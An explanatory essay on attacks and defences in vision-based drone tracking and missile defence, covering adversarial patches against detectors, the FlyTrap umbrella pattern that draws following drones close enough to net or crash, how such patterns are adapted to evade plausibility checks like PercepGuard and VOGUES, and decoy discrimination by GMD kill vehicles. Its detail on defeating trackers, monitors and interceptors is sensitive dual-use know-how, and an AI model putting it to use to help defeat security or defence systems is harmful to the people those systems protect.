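The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which the detector's maker adds attacked pictures with the correct labels to the training data. Zhu and colleagues tested it in simulation alongside four methods that alter the picture before it reaches the detector, such as JPEG compression and smoothing. The detector missed 96.3% of the cars without a defence and still missed between 88.8% and 94.8% with one, depending on which of the five was used.

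The team that designed the attack ran those tests, and a defender might tune the methods better. But the defender also has to generate attack patterns to train the detector on. Each of the Dutch team's patches took about 30 hours to compute on one graphics card of the time, so twenty different patterns would have taken 600 hours, and a detector trained on them may still fail against a new one.

Another approach is to find the patch and neutralise it. Adhikari and colleagues describe one method that smooths unusually sharp local changes in brightness and another that masks areas whose pixels are unusually hard to predict. Masking a pattern on a car's roof leaves the bonnet and boot for the detector to recognise, but if a drone is painted all over, masking removes the target along with the pattern.

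For an interceptor, however, the alarm is useful. A patch of busy colour in an open sky is very likely the target, so the interceptor could steer towards it, much as a seeker in home-on-jam mode steers towards a laser. Over a town or a forest, many harmless objects would raise the same alarm. The Dutch team was working on a system that passes suspected patches to an operator, who would probably recognise an aircraft at a glance despite the paint. Such a system might have missed the team's dull patch, but that patch was also much less effective against the detector.

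Certified defences go further and guarantee that no patch up to a stated size can change the answer. One type shows a classifier only a narrow vertical band of the picture at a time and lets the bands vote. A patch m pixels wide can touch at most

m + s − 1

bands that are each s pixels wide. Each touched band could take a vote from the winning label and give it to the runner-up, so the result is certain if the winner leads by more than twice this number. With 100 bands 5 pixels wide and a patch of up to 10 pixels, the patch touches at most 14 bands and the lead has to exceed 28 votes. A result of 60 to 30 is safe, but 55 to 40 is not.

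The guarantee requires running the classifier 100 times instead of once. Lenhard and colleagues measured 2.9 milliseconds per run for an ordinary detector on a data-centre graphics card, and at that speed one picture would take 0.29 seconds. The guarantee also depends on most of the evidence lying outside the patch. If a pattern covers the whole drone, it touches every band that shows any part of the drone, and the guarantee no longer holds. Adhikari and colleagues add that the early certified methods only classify pictures, and that locating an object raises further difficulties.

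Checks that compare successive frames may catch a pattern that works only in some frames. The next section covers these checks together with attacks on tracking.

### Drones in front of trees

Ordinary camouflage also defeats detectors, sometimes by accident. A drone in front of trees can be hard to spot because its rotor arms resemble branches. To detect such drones, Lenhard and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center combine a YOLO detector with FEDER, a network that analyses fine texture separately from broad shading to find camouflaged objects such as animals. In their example sequence, FEDER found the drone in front of the trees but did worse once it flew clear of them, where YOLO succeeded.

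The team trained the system mostly on artificial images and tested it on recordings from fixed ground cameras. Where trees dominated the background, the combined system missed 8.5% of the drones. The best ordinary detector, YOLOv8l, missed 16.6%, and four others missed between 33% and 41%. The 8.5% figure matches the paper's results for drones larger than 16 by 16 pixels, but the system missed only 8.2% of drones of all sizes, so excluding small drones does not explain the improvement.

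The comparison is also uneven because the combined system received images cropped around the drone's known position, while the ordinary detectors searched whole images. An interceptor could make such crops only after it had started tracking the drone. The cropping probably doesn't explain the gain, though, because an older detector, YOLOv5l, did worse on the crops than on whole images.

The benefit was smaller in a more varied scene with buildings and sky. The share of missed drones fell from 21.5% to about 19%, while the share of detections that were false rose from 0.8% to between 5% and 12%, depending on how the team cut the pictures. The system also takes 12.4 milliseconds per picture instead of 2.9. If an interceptor's computer were ten times slower than the data-centre card, it would process 8 frames per second instead of 34.

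Lenhard and colleagues did not test adversarial patterns, and there is no particular reason to expect FEDER to protect against them. FEDER is itself a neural network, so a designer with a copy could include it when computing the pattern.

Many false detections came from small details such as reflections in windows. When the system used another version of its detector, discarding everything smaller than 16 by 16 pixels cut the share of false detections from 25.8% to 6.7%. This filter is acceptable for guarding a building, but it would make an interceptor with the example camera ignore every Shahed more than 286 m away.

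## An umbrella pattern that misleads tracking drones

*FlyTrap* tested a printed umbrella that changed where real drones flew, whereas the tests on cars and aircraft used detectors that didn't steer anything. A team at the University of California, Irvine, presented the study in February 2026 at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). The drones were small consumer models that follow a person at a set distance, a function sold under names such as Active Track. In some flights, the umbrella drew the drone close enough to the umbrella's holder to be netted or struck.

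### Distance from the size of a box

To make a drone follow a person this way, the user marks the person on a screen, and the software stores that part of the picture as a template. In every later frame, a neural network called a single-object tracker searches for matches to the template and returns several candidate boxes with confidence scores. The software keeps the box with the highest score. A second program turns or shifts the drone to keep this box in the middle of the picture, and flies the drone forwards or backwards to keep the box at its original size, so the drone does not need to measure its distance to the person.

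The second step relies on the geometry of a simple camera:

length in the picture = focal length × real length / distance

In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall appears 142 pixels tall from 12 m away. If the person walks away, the bounding box around them shrinks, and the drone follows until the box is 142 pixels tall again.

If the person stands still but the tracker puts its box around something only half as tall, 0.85 m, the box measures 71 pixels, the same as if the person had walked away to 24 m. The drone flies forwards until the box is back to 142 pixels, which happens 6 m from the person, half the original distance. The Irvine team calls this a distance-pulling attack.

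The paper measures the shrinking inconsistently. It defines the "shrink rate" as the area of the box divided by the visible area of the umbrella, but its proof multiplies a length by this rate. Its remark that a rate of 0.5 halves the distance is correct if the rate is a ratio of lengths, but not if it is a ratio of areas. A box with half the area and the same shape is 71% as long, so it would draw the drone from 12 m to 8.5 m instead of 6 m. To halve the distance, the box has to lose three quarters of its area.

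### Why a painted figure pulls only so far

Suppose the umbrella shows a human figure 40 cm tall and the tracker locks on to it. The drone approaches until the figure looks as tall as the person originally did. A drone that started 12 m away would stop at 2.8 m, and one that started 2 m away would come within half a metre, close enough to hit.

To draw a drone from 12 m to half a metre, the tracker's box would have to end up around something only 7 cm long. The team therefore computed some patterns to work at a series of simulated distances, so that the tracker locks onto an ever smaller part of the umbrella as the drone gets closer. This method, which the team calls progressive distance-pulling, relies on a closer camera resolving finer detail, which the tracker can then mistake for the target.

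Such a pattern may work better because trackers search for the target only near the previous box, in a window whose size depends on that box. When the box shrinks, the window shrinks too and may contain less of the real person. In one test video, the box stayed on the pattern as another person walked close past the umbrella. Some trackers are partly protected because they penalise boxes that differ greatly from the original size.

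*FlyTrap* describes earlier attacks on trackers that altered individual pixels in recorded video, and physical attacks that used television screens, printed sheets or a projector. Most had a different aim, which was to make the tracker lose its target or move the box to the wrong place. The operator can correct this by selecting the target again, but that would not free a drone caught in a net. The physical tools would also be awkward outdoors, because a letter-size sheet is barely visible from the air and a projector needs dim light and a flat surface close by.

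### A pattern against a photograph

The team first tested its patterns digitally. It filmed four people opening umbrellas in several outdoor places and pasted computed patterns onto the umbrellas in the videos. The four trackers tested were MixFormer, which uses a newer type of network called a transformer, and three versions of SiamRPN, an older and faster design. The tests were white-box, with a separate pattern for each tracker.

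For comparison, the team pasted photographs of the people onto the umbrellas, choosing the figure size that worked best. Using a small picture of a person is an obvious way to try to fool a person-tracker and requires no knowledge of neural networks.

A frame counted as a success if the box lay entirely on the umbrella, was small enough and had a high enough confidence score. The final score is the share of successful frames averaged over 81 combinations of size and confidence limits, so it does not measure the share of drones that the pattern would fool.

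| Test videos | Photograph | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| People and places used to compute the pattern | 36.0% | 53.6% |
| New place | 27.3% | 61.8% |
| New person | 15.0% | 56.6% |
| New person and new place | 12.6% | 34.0% |

The computed pattern's advantage is larger when the person or place is new. This matters for a real attack because the designer can't know who will hold the umbrella or where. But each row is based on only six or seven videos, and the pattern scored better in new places than in familiar ones, so the videos probably differed in difficulty.

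The photographs may also have been at a disadvantage. The paper reports 96 combinations of 16 photographs and 6 videos, which implies that the team tried every photograph in every video, including photographs of somebody else. A person carrying their own picture might do better than the 36% average. The photographs did better than the progressive pattern on one SiamRPN version, by 37.2% to 35.6%. Patterns computed without the progressive method averaged 33.9%, slightly less than the photographs.

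The patterns worked poorly on trackers they were not made for. In these tests, the average score fell to 4.0% for the progressive patterns and was 13.1% for those computed without the progressive method. The best of the non-progressive patterns, made for MixFormer, scored 18.2%, probably because it contains a shape that other trackers also responded to, one that looks like a standing person. The progressive pattern for MixFormer looks like a cascade of nested structures and depends more on that one network. A designer therefore has to choose between a pattern that pulls the drone further and one that works on more trackers.

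### A drone carried by hand

To include the effect of the drone's movement, the team built its own target-following drone from a commercial frame, a small computer and a 640 by 480 pixel camera. For safety, and to make distances easier to measure, a person carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it, until the tracker's box had grown back to its original size.

The test was closed-loop only in the sense that each step forward changed the next picture. A person carrying a drone does not overshoot, tilt the camera to accelerate or react a fraction of a second late, as a drone in flight can. The test can therefore show where the drone would come to rest, but not whether it would get there in flight.

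The team tested each umbrella in seven trials, with starting distances between 6 and 12 m. They set three distance limits: 9 m for a net gun, 6 m for DoubleStar's lamp attack on stereo cameras, and 0.5 m for a crash. Every umbrella brought the drone within 9 m in all seven trials, but if the starts were a metre apart, four of the seven were already within that limit, which makes the result less impressive. The drone also came within 6 m in every trial except one, across all the umbrellas.

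The patterns differed much more clearly at the crash limit. Each of the two progressive patterns drew the drone to within half a metre in all seven of its trials, while the other four patterns never did. This matches the geometry, since a figure of fixed size stops drawing the drone closer at a fixed fraction of the starting distance. Seven successes in seven trials are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 60%. The team also ran these trials with a person and place that it had used to compute the patterns.

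### Ten flights for each drone

The most important test used three commercial drones whose tracking software the team did not know. The team flew each drone ten times. An observer walked alongside the flight path and estimated the drone's horizontal position from markers on the ground, and the team took its height from the drone's log or controller.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Crash (within 0.5 m) |
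|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

In one recorded flight of the Mini 4 Pro, the controller's screen showed the tracking box shrinking to a small part of the umbrella. The drone then flew forwards at 5 m/s while descending at 2.5 m/s. The view of the screen links this movement to the shrinking box, which a video of the drone alone could not do.

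Ten flights give only a rough success rate. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, so the difference between the Neo and the HoverAir could easily be due to chance. For the Mini 4 Pro, no crashes in ten flights is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 30%.

The team suspects that the two lighter drones crashed because they lack the tracker checks that more advanced models have. According to the drone news site DroneXL (2026), the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors, so it had nothing on board to check its camera against. Both explanations are plausible, but the starting distances may matter as much. To cause a crash, the box has to shrink to a quarter of its original length if the drone starts 2 m away, but to a twenty-fourth if it starts 12 m away. The successful umbrella did not have a progressive pattern, so it probably would not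 have drawn a Mini 4 Pro all the way in, even if the drone had no safeguards.

Of the printed patterns, only the one with the human-like shape, which had transferred best in the digital tests, worked on the commercial drones. To check whether the pattern itself was responsible, the team repeated the test ten times with a plain black umbrella. None of the drones reacted, so hiding behind an umbrella is not enough. Another printed umbrella with a similar distribution of light and dark also failed, which makes brightness an unlikely explanation.

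A more useful comparison would have been an umbrella printed with an ordinary picture of a small person. The team tested photographs only digitally, so the flights don't show how much better the computed pattern works than a photograph. If a printed photograph worked as well, the umbrella would be closer to a decoy than to an adversarial pattern, and its maker wouldn't need to know anything about any tracker.

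A pilot watching the video would see an umbrella with a figure on it and could stop the drone, though perhaps not in time if the drone started 2 m away.

### Does the box move like a person?

One defence, PercepGuard, checks whether the tracker's output is plausible. It uses a small neural network to classify the tracked object by how the tracker's last ten boxes move and change shape. If the drone is supposed to be following a person and the boxes don't match a pedestrian's movement and shape, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It was designed for self-driving vehicles, and the Irvine team applied it to their umbrella videos.

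VOGUES checks the tracker's output against other software running on the same picture. A separate detector has to find a person in roughly the same place, and a program that estimates limb positions has to find a body that moves naturally. If either test fails, VOGUES raises an alarm. Its developers had not released the part that judges limb movement, so the Irvine team trained a replacement, whose results may differ from the original's.

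The table shows how often each check raised an alarm, averaged over the four trackers.

| What the camera saw | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Person without an umbrella | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Person with an ordinary umbrella | Not reported | 66.3% |
| Pattern computed without regard to the check | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Pattern computed to pass the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard detected most of the original attack but almost none of the version adapted to evade it. An attacker who knows the check can add it as a requirement when computing the pattern. In this case, the tracker's false box had to keep the proportions of a standing person. The box was still too small, but its shape and movement resembled those of a real person walking away.

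This did little to weaken the attack. With the PercepGuard requirement, the patterns' average score in the digital tests rose from 53.6% to 57.3%. With the VOGUES requirement, which involves fooling several networks at once, it fell to 48.0%.

VOGUES held up better in one respect, since it still raised an alarm in over half the cases with the adapted pattern. But an ordinary umbrella set it off slightly more often, probably because it hides most of the body that the detector and the limb program are meant to find. An alarm from VOGUES can therefore show that something is covering the person, but not whether it is dangerous.

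How much this matters depends on what the drone does after an alarm. At 20 frames per second, an alarm rate of 52.4% would produce about ten alarms a second, so a drone that hovered at the first one would be safe from the umbrella. But it would be nearly useless, because ordinary tracking would produce a false alarm every second or two. Hovering only when most frames in a second raise an alarm would avoid most of these interruptions. The drone would still stop following anyone who opened an umbrella in the rain, but that may be acceptable for a camera drone.

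### A smooth flight towards the wrong place

VisionGuard looks for attacks in the vehicle's movement rather than in the camera image. It predicts the next speed from earlier ones and raises an alarm if the actual movement differs too much from the prediction. Attacks on detectors often work in some frames and fail in others, which makes the vehicle jerk. A single-object tracker smooths out such changes because it starts each search from its last result, and an attacker can shrink the bounding box around the target gradually.

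The Irvine team tested VisionGuard in a flight simulator. The attack raised no alarm at any setting tried, including some at which normal following raised alarms. However, the test used a single attack sequence of about 13 seconds, in which the drone and person moved only along a straight line. It shows that a smooth attack can pass a test of smoothness, which is almost true by definition, but it doesn't measure how often VisionGuard would miss such attacks.

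For all these results, the team assumed that the attacker knows both the tracker and the check. It pasted its adapted patterns into videos and did not fly a commercial drone against them. It computed separate patterns for PercepGuard and VOGUES, so a drone that ran both, or changed its check with a software update, might be harder to fool.

A better check would use a measurement that the pattern can't change. DroneXL suggests confirming the camera's estimate with other sensors, such as depth sensors. A drone without a depth sensor could use its height instead. This would fail on a hillside, but on level ground the distance to the person is the drone's height above them divided by the sine of the angle at which the camera looks down. From 6 m up, a person 12 m away is 30 degrees below the horizontal, and a person 8 m away is 49 degrees below. The camera has to look down more steeply at a closer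 person, even if the umbrella shrinks the box.

Other defences are less ready. According to the paper, there is no known certified defence or adversarial training designed for single-object trackers. One existing method cleans each picture before tracking, but it targets changes to individual pixels and is too slow for a flying drone.

### Replies from manufacturers and attempts to repeat the work

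The team told both manufacturers about its results before publishing them. DJI confirmed to Military.com that it had received the findings, but declined to comment on the uses described because its products "are not intended for military purposes" (*What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, 2026). It is unclear whether DJI has changed its tracking software. The article includes no reply from HoverAir.

The press coverage relies on the team's own tests. *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own* (Magill, 2026) describes how the umbrella could help fugitives escape police drones or protect people from stalkers. Its headline is misleading, because the kind of umbrella most people own had no effect on any of the three drones. *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* (Bell, 2026) quotes the lead author, Shaoyuan Xie, as saying that the use of autonomous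 drones in law enforcement should be reconsidered. The team did not test a police drone. Its paper mentions one with a zoom camera that can track a vehicle from 4.8 km away, whereas the team tested the umbrella mostly within 20 m.

Other researchers can rerun the digital tests because the code, videos and trained models are public. *FlyTrap* has a badge for availability on secartifacts, a website that lists the results of reviews of such material, but not the badges for working code and reproduced results. The listing doesn't show whether the team applied for those badges, so their absence doesn't mean the material failed review. The public package covers the flights only through videos and evaluation scripts, so anyone checking the 60% and 80% crash rates would have to print the umbrella and fly the same drones, preferably with the same software versions.

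### Following and intercepting

A following drone has to keep its distance from its target, so making it come closer defeats its purpose. An interceptor is already trying to get as close as it can, so if a pattern made the target look further away, most interceptors would keep flying towards it.

The pattern affects a following drone and an interceptor differently because the following drone uses the size of the bounding box to control its distance, while an interceptor steering by proportional navigation mainly needs the direction to the box's centre. If the box shrinks to cover only part of the target, its centre is still on the target. Even if a pattern on a Shahed drew the box to one wingtip, the interceptor would come as close as if it had steered towards a lamp there, and an interceptor that has to collide with its target would still strike the wing.

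The false size could matter if the interceptor uses it to estimate distance. If the box were half as wide as the target, the software would estimate that a target 5 m away was 10 m away, and a warhead triggered by this estimate would detonate too late. The false size could also disrupt the form of proportional navigation that multiplies by closing speed. If the box stayed the same size throughout the approach, as a progressive pattern is meant to achieve, the estimated distance would stay constant. The estimated closing speed and commanded acceleration would then be zero, and the interceptor would stop correcting its course. The simpler form, which uses only the rotation of the line of sight, would be unaffected. An interceptor could also avoid the problem by calculating closing speed from its own airspeed and the radar's measurement of the target.

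Such a pattern would be easier to detect from an interceptor than from a following drone, because the box around the target should grow as an interceptor closes in but stay the same size when a drone keeps its distance. An interceptor chasing a 200 km/h Shahed at 300 km/h closes from 50 m to 25 m in 0.9 seconds, and the Shahed should then look twice as wide. If the box did not grow, the Shahed would have to be flying at 300 km/h as well. This check is weaker against a jet-powered Geran, which may be that fast.

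The pattern also has little time to work against a fast interceptor. The Irvine team computed its patterns for distances up to 20 m, and some still worked at 30 to 40 m. An interceptor chasing its target and closing at 28 m/s covers the last 20 m in 0.7 seconds, or about 21 frames. If the two met head-on while flying at the same speeds, this would take 0.14 seconds, or about 4 frames. A larger pattern would work from further away. One spread across a 2.5 m wingspan would look as large from 50 m as a one-metre umbrella does from 20 m, but a chasing interceptor would still be less than two seconds from impact.

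Another advantage a person has over an aircraft is being able to point the umbrella at the drone. In simulation, the patterns tolerated an aiming error of about 10 degrees and became much weaker at 30. The upper surface of an aircraft's wing is almost edge-on to an interceptor coming from behind, far outside that range. The fins and the rear of the fuselage face the interceptor more directly but have much less space for a pattern.

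The timing also differs. The Irvine tracker stored its template before the umbrella opened, so it was matching against a person when the pattern appeared. A painted drone carries its pattern from the start, though the interceptor can't resolve it at first. A template stored at 500 m is a blur about nine pixels wide, and the tracker has to update it as the target grows in the image. The updated template may include the paint, which would help the tracker keep following the drone.

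To make an interceptor miss, a pattern would have to move the tracker's box well away from the target or make the tracker lose the target for long enough. *FlyTrap* did not attempt either. It required the false box to lie entirely on the umbrella, because a box elsewhere would not draw the drone to the person holding the umbrella. The earlier attacks that displaced a tracker's box have a more relevant aim, but the projector would have no surface to project onto in open sky. *FlyTrap* also lists none of these attacks as tested on a drone in flight.

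The umbrella result is more relevant to military drones that hold a set distance from what they watch, such as a reconnaissance drone that follows a vehicle by camera. It could also apply to an interceptor that matches its target's speed and waits for the right distance before firing a net. If the camera supplied that distance, a false box could make the interceptor come too close or fire at the wrong moment. The DroneHunter also captures drones with nets, but it uses radar, so a printed pattern would not change the distance it measures.

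## Infrared kill vehicles and decoys in missile defence

The interceptors that protect the United States against intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) also home on infrared radiation, but in space and at a far higher speed than any drone. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system has 44 of them in silos in Alaska and California. Each is a rocket that carries a kill vehicle, a craft 1.4 m long with an infrared seeker and small thrusters, which destroys a nuclear warhead by colliding with it. An attacker may be able to defeat the kill vehicle by releasing decoys that resemble the warhead, without hiding the warhead or dazzling the seeker.

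The American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) describes an attempt to intercept an ICBM. The ICBM's engines burn for three to five minutes. The warhead, the empty last stage and any debris or decoys then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Satellites and radars track them, computers predict a meeting point, and the interceptor flies there and releases the kill vehicle. The kill vehicle's seeker observes the whole group, its computer selects one object, and its thrusters push it into that object's path.

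### A point of light until the last two seconds

Terminal homing lasts about a minute, and for nearly all of it the seeker can't resolve the warhead's shape. Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, gives the seeker's array as 256 by 256 pixels and assumes a field of view of one degree. Each pixel then covers 0.068 milliradians, an eighth of the angle covered by a pixel in the example camera from earlier sections. But in a 2001 test the kill vehicle and the target closed at 7.4 km/s, so a minute before impact they were 444 km apart and one pixel covered 30 m. A warhead 2 m long doesn't span two pixels until it is about 15 km away, two seconds before impact.

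By the time the kill vehicle can make out an object's shape, it is too late to choose another object. Wright cites a design for an advanced kill vehicle that could accelerate sideways at four times the acceleration of gravity. It would move 20 m sideways in one second, but the objects may be hundreds of metres or several kilometres apart. Reaching an object 1 km to the side would take about seven seconds, so the kill vehicle would have to start moving sideways more than 50 km away, where the warhead still appears as a single point.

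### Why a balloon keeps up with a warhead

Gravity gives every object at the same place the same acceleration, whatever its mass. In the atmosphere, drag separates light objects from heavy ones. The deceleration it causes is

drag deceleration = ρ × v² × C × A / (2m)

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, C a number that depends on shape, A the frontal area and m the mass. A balloon has a large area and little mass, so air stops it quickly. Above the atmosphere ρ is close to zero, the whole term vanishes, and a balloon and a warhead released together at the same velocity stay on practically the same path.

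Light decoys travel with the warhead until an altitude of about 100 km, where the air starts to slow them more than the warhead and they fall behind. A defence could wait for this to tell them apart, but the warhead would then be less than a minute from its target, so the interceptors would have to be based close to every place they protect.

### Brightness, temperature and flicker

The seeker can measure how bright each point is in several infrared bands and how the brightness changes. In simplified form, the signal in one band is

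signal = ε × A × B(T) / d²

Here ε is the object's emissivity, A the area facing the seeker, d the distance and B(T) the radiation that a perfect emitter at temperature T gives off in that band. One measurement can't separate a small warm object from a large cool one. Dividing the signals from two bands cancels the area and the distance, and if the emissivity is the same in both, only the temperature is left. An object at 27 °C radiates about equally at wavelengths of 8 and 12 micrometres, while one at −23 °C radiates only about two thirds as much at 8 as at 12. (Reflected sunlight and heat from the Earth complicate this.)

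Changes in an object's brightness over time also give the seeker information about its motion. A tumbling object presents its side and its end in turn, so its brightness rises and falls, while one that spins steadily about its long axis gives a more constant signal.

The software then compares these features with reference data, which are predictions of how a warhead and each kind of decoy will look at that point in the flight, and ranks the objects by how likely each is to be the warhead. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes this method in the software of an early kill vehicle.

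How well a seeker can tell a warhead from a decoy by brightness depends on how large the difference in brightness is relative to the measurement error. If the seeker's readings typically err by 20% of the warhead's brightness, it will almost never confuse the warhead with a decoy six times as bright. If the decoy is only 10% brighter, a program that picks the dimmer object will be right about 64% of the time, which is not much better than guessing.

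Decoys pose a different problem from the adversarial patterns of the last two sections, which mislead a neural network but not a person who looks at the same picture. A good decoy sends the seeker nearly the same radiation as a warhead would, so neither a person nor a better-trained network could tell the two apart from the seeker's measurements. The defender therefore needs to know the attacker's warhead and decoys in advance, whereas with adversarial patterns it is the attacker who benefits from knowing the defender's model.

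### Four interceptors and ten objects

Suppose a warhead travels with nine decoys that the defence can't tell from it, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting the object it aims at. If the defence sends four interceptors to four different objects, the chance that one of the four is the warhead is 4 in 10, so

probability of destroying the warhead = 4/10 × 0.8 = 32%

Sending all four interceptors to the same object would be worse. They would have a 99.8% chance of destroying it, but only a one in ten chance of having picked the warhead, so the overall chance of destroying the warhead is about 10%. Ten interceptors, one for each object, raise that chance to 80%, and twenty, two for each object, raise it to 96%.

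Even a modest ability to tell decoys from the warhead helps a lot. If the sensors could rule out six decoys, the same four interceptors would cover all the remaining objects, and the chance of intercepting the warhead would rise from 32% to 80%. If the sensors could only rank the objects, and the warhead were among the top four 70% of the time, the chance would be 56%.

The calculation assumes that interceptors fail independently. Two interceptors with a shared design fault may both miss for the same reason, and the American Physical Society points out that extra shots don't help in that case. The society also expects the defence to fire four or five interceptors at each object it can't identify, which would use up all 44 on about ten objects. The study's larger scenario is a salvo of ten North Korean missiles. If each released nine perfect decoys, there would be 100 objects, and 44 interceptors,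 each with an 80% chance of destroying its target, would give the defence a 35% chance of destroying any given warhead.

### The argument of 2000

*Countermeasures* (Fetter, Sessler and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the planned US national missile defence would be ineffective against even limited attacks from emerging missile states. Eleven physicists and engineers wrote it, and the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy group critical of the programme, published it with a security studies group at MIT. Besides the physics above, its argument depends on the premise that an attacking country's skill with countermeasures would be consistent with its skill with missiles. One of the eleven stated this premise in the Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*.

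According to StrategyPage's *Strategic Weapons* (2000), the Pentagon replied that summer that its critics lacked the data to judge the system, and that no decoy can copy a warhead's heat, speed, radar reflection and size at once unless it is as large and heavy as a real warhead. The second point is serious, because each additional feature a sensor measures makes imitation harder. But speed does not help distinguish a decoy from a warhead in a vacuum. The attacker can also change how the warhead looks, so that a decoy no longer has to resemble a standard one.

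Mike Munn, Lockheed's chief scientist for missile defence in the 1980s, gave GAO an opinion between those of the two sides. He agreed that warheads and decoys probably look different in the infrared, but he said that using the difference depends on measuring it precisely and predicting it accurately beforehand.

It is unclear how capable an attacker's countermeasures would be. A programme official told GAO that "nations of concern" could develop only simple targets, but the American Physical Society cites a 1999 US intelligence assessment that such countries would probably have countermeasures by the time they flight-tested ICBMs. In American tests, balloon decoys failed to inflate properly in 1997 and 2000 and did not deploy at all in 2008, which is some evidence that decoys are difficult to get right. However, a faulty decoy may also cause problems for the defence. A television crew was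 filming Ronald Kadish, who ran the programme, when the balloon failed in 2000, and Wright quotes him as saying, "This presents a problem for the system that we didn't expect."

### The 1997 sensor test

The fiercest dispute was over a flight in June 1997 that did not attempt an interception. A rocket carried a seeker built by Boeing past a mock warhead and eight decoys. The contractor TRW later analysed the recordings with its software and reported that the software had ranked the mock warhead first.

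GAO reported that the seeker did not cool to its intended temperature and that noise from its power supply appeared as false targets. A Boeing engineer tracked the objects by hand because the company's post-flight processing tools were not fully developed. TRW's analysis used only about a third of the recorded signals. The contractors said they left out the rest because the seeker's temperature was unstable early in the flight and the images streaked at the end. GAO could not confirm that they had kept all the usable data. When TRW later analysed a few more seconds of data, one decoy ranked higher than before, but the warhead still ranked first.

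TRW fired the engineer Nira Schwartz in 1996 after she criticised a planned addition to the software. She sued the company and later alleged that it had misreported the test. In May 2000 Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and co-author of *Countermeasures*, wrote to the White House that the objects had shown no differences the seeker could use, and that the programme and its contractors had tampered with the data to hide this.

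Two groups had already reviewed TRW's software during the fraud investigation. The Phase One Engineering Team, a panel of scientists from federally funded research centres, judged the software well designed and largely reproduced TRW's result, but the team started from signals that Boeing and TRW had processed. Nichols, a support contractor, used simulated objects and gave the software perfect knowledge of how they would look, according to GAO's companion report of the same day, also titled *Missile Defense* (2002). In GAO's view, neither review proved or disproved TRW's claim. The Justice Department had decided in 1999 not to join the lawsuit.

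The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reported that GAO found no fraud, and that the Pentagon and the contractors called GAO's findings irrelevant because the programme had since chosen another design. That is a fair answer to the findings on the cooling fault and the noisy power supply, but not to those on the software's reliance on prior knowledge, which Wright also describes in the later system. Wright goes further than GAO, writing that the early sensor tests found the kill vehicle unable to distinguish some decoys from the warhead. GAO recorded only that nobody had independently verified the claim that it could.

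### Which decoys flew in the intercept tests

The first intercept attempts were meant to include the same nine objects as the 1997 flight, but the programme manager cut the set to the mock warhead and one large balloon. Postol saw this as a way to hide the seeker's weakness. Officials told GAO that an outside panel had advised them to show they could hit a simple target before adding decoys. Raytheon, which built the kill vehicle for these tests, had wanted to keep all nine objects and was confident of finding the warhead, so a cover-up is less plausible as the whole explanation.

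The table follows Wright's account of the tests up to 2017 in which the kill vehicle hit the target. Wright worked for UCS, and some of his brightness figures are estimates based on earlier flights.

| Test | Decoys that deployed | Brightness compared with the mock warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | One large balloon | About six times as bright |
| 2001 (two tests) | One somewhat smaller balloon | More than three times as bright |
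| 2002 (two tests) | The same kind, plus two small balloons | About three times as bright; a third to a half as bright |
| 2006 and 2007 | None | |
| 2008 | None, because they failed to deploy | |
| 2014 | Apparently two | Not public |
| 2017 | Apparently one | Much dimmer |

In every case where the brightness is known, the decoys looked clearly different from the warhead, and Wright adds that the kill vehicle received this information before the flight. In one of the 2001 tests, the objects were also almost lined up along the seeker's line of sight, which kept them all in its narrow view until late in the approach. In its *Assessment*, written in 2001, the Union of Concerned Scientists conceded that such limits may suit a programme at an early stage. That justification has weakened with time, as the American Physical Society found that no GMD test had included complex countermeasures as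 of 2021.

In 2017 the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the programme, made its first interception of an ICBM-class target. Its director, Jim Syring, called the test realistic and said it replicated a threat that worried the agency, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat*. His description is compatible with Wright's account if he was referring to the missile's speed and range rather than the difficulty of its decoys.

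### Eleven hits in twenty tests

The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) lists 12 successful GMD intercepts in 19 attempts. The American Physical Society counts 11 successes in 20 tests, including one after the agency's list ends.

The totals differ mainly because of three tests. The agency's figures add up if it counts a 2019 test with two interceptors as two successes and leaves out a 2004 test in which the interceptor never launched. It also counts as a success a glancing blow in 2006 that did not destroy the warhead. By the same rules, the agency's record would now be 13 successes in 20 attempts.

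None of the failures on the agency's list was a collision with a decoy. Three times the kill vehicle did not separate from its rocket, and twice the interceptor did not launch. The other three causes were a cooling fault, a sensor problem and a guidance error. The record therefore measures how reliably the machinery works and shows little about how well the kill vehicle can tell warheads from decoys. The 80% chance of a hit in the example above is higher than the hit rate under either count.

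In the 2019 test, the first interceptor struck the target, and the second detected the hit and struck a piece of debris (Defence Blog's *U.S. Missile Defense Agency complete historic missile interceptors test*). The most recent interception on the public record appears to be that of 11 December 2023, when an interceptor released its kill vehicle earlier in flight than usual, to give the operators more time, and hit an intermediate-range target (Defense and Munitions' *U.S. Missile Defense Agency*).

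### What radar and more time could add

A radar can observe the objects for many minutes, while the kill vehicle has only about one minute. Radar also measures distance and speed directly, and a decoy that matches a warhead in the infrared may reflect radio waves differently. Suppose infrared and radar each independently rule out half of the decoys. Of nine decoys, about two would remain, and four interceptors would usually be enough to target them and the warhead. But a sensor could also rule out the warhead by mistake. If each sensor independently did so one time in ten, the warhead would remain among the targets only 81% of the time.

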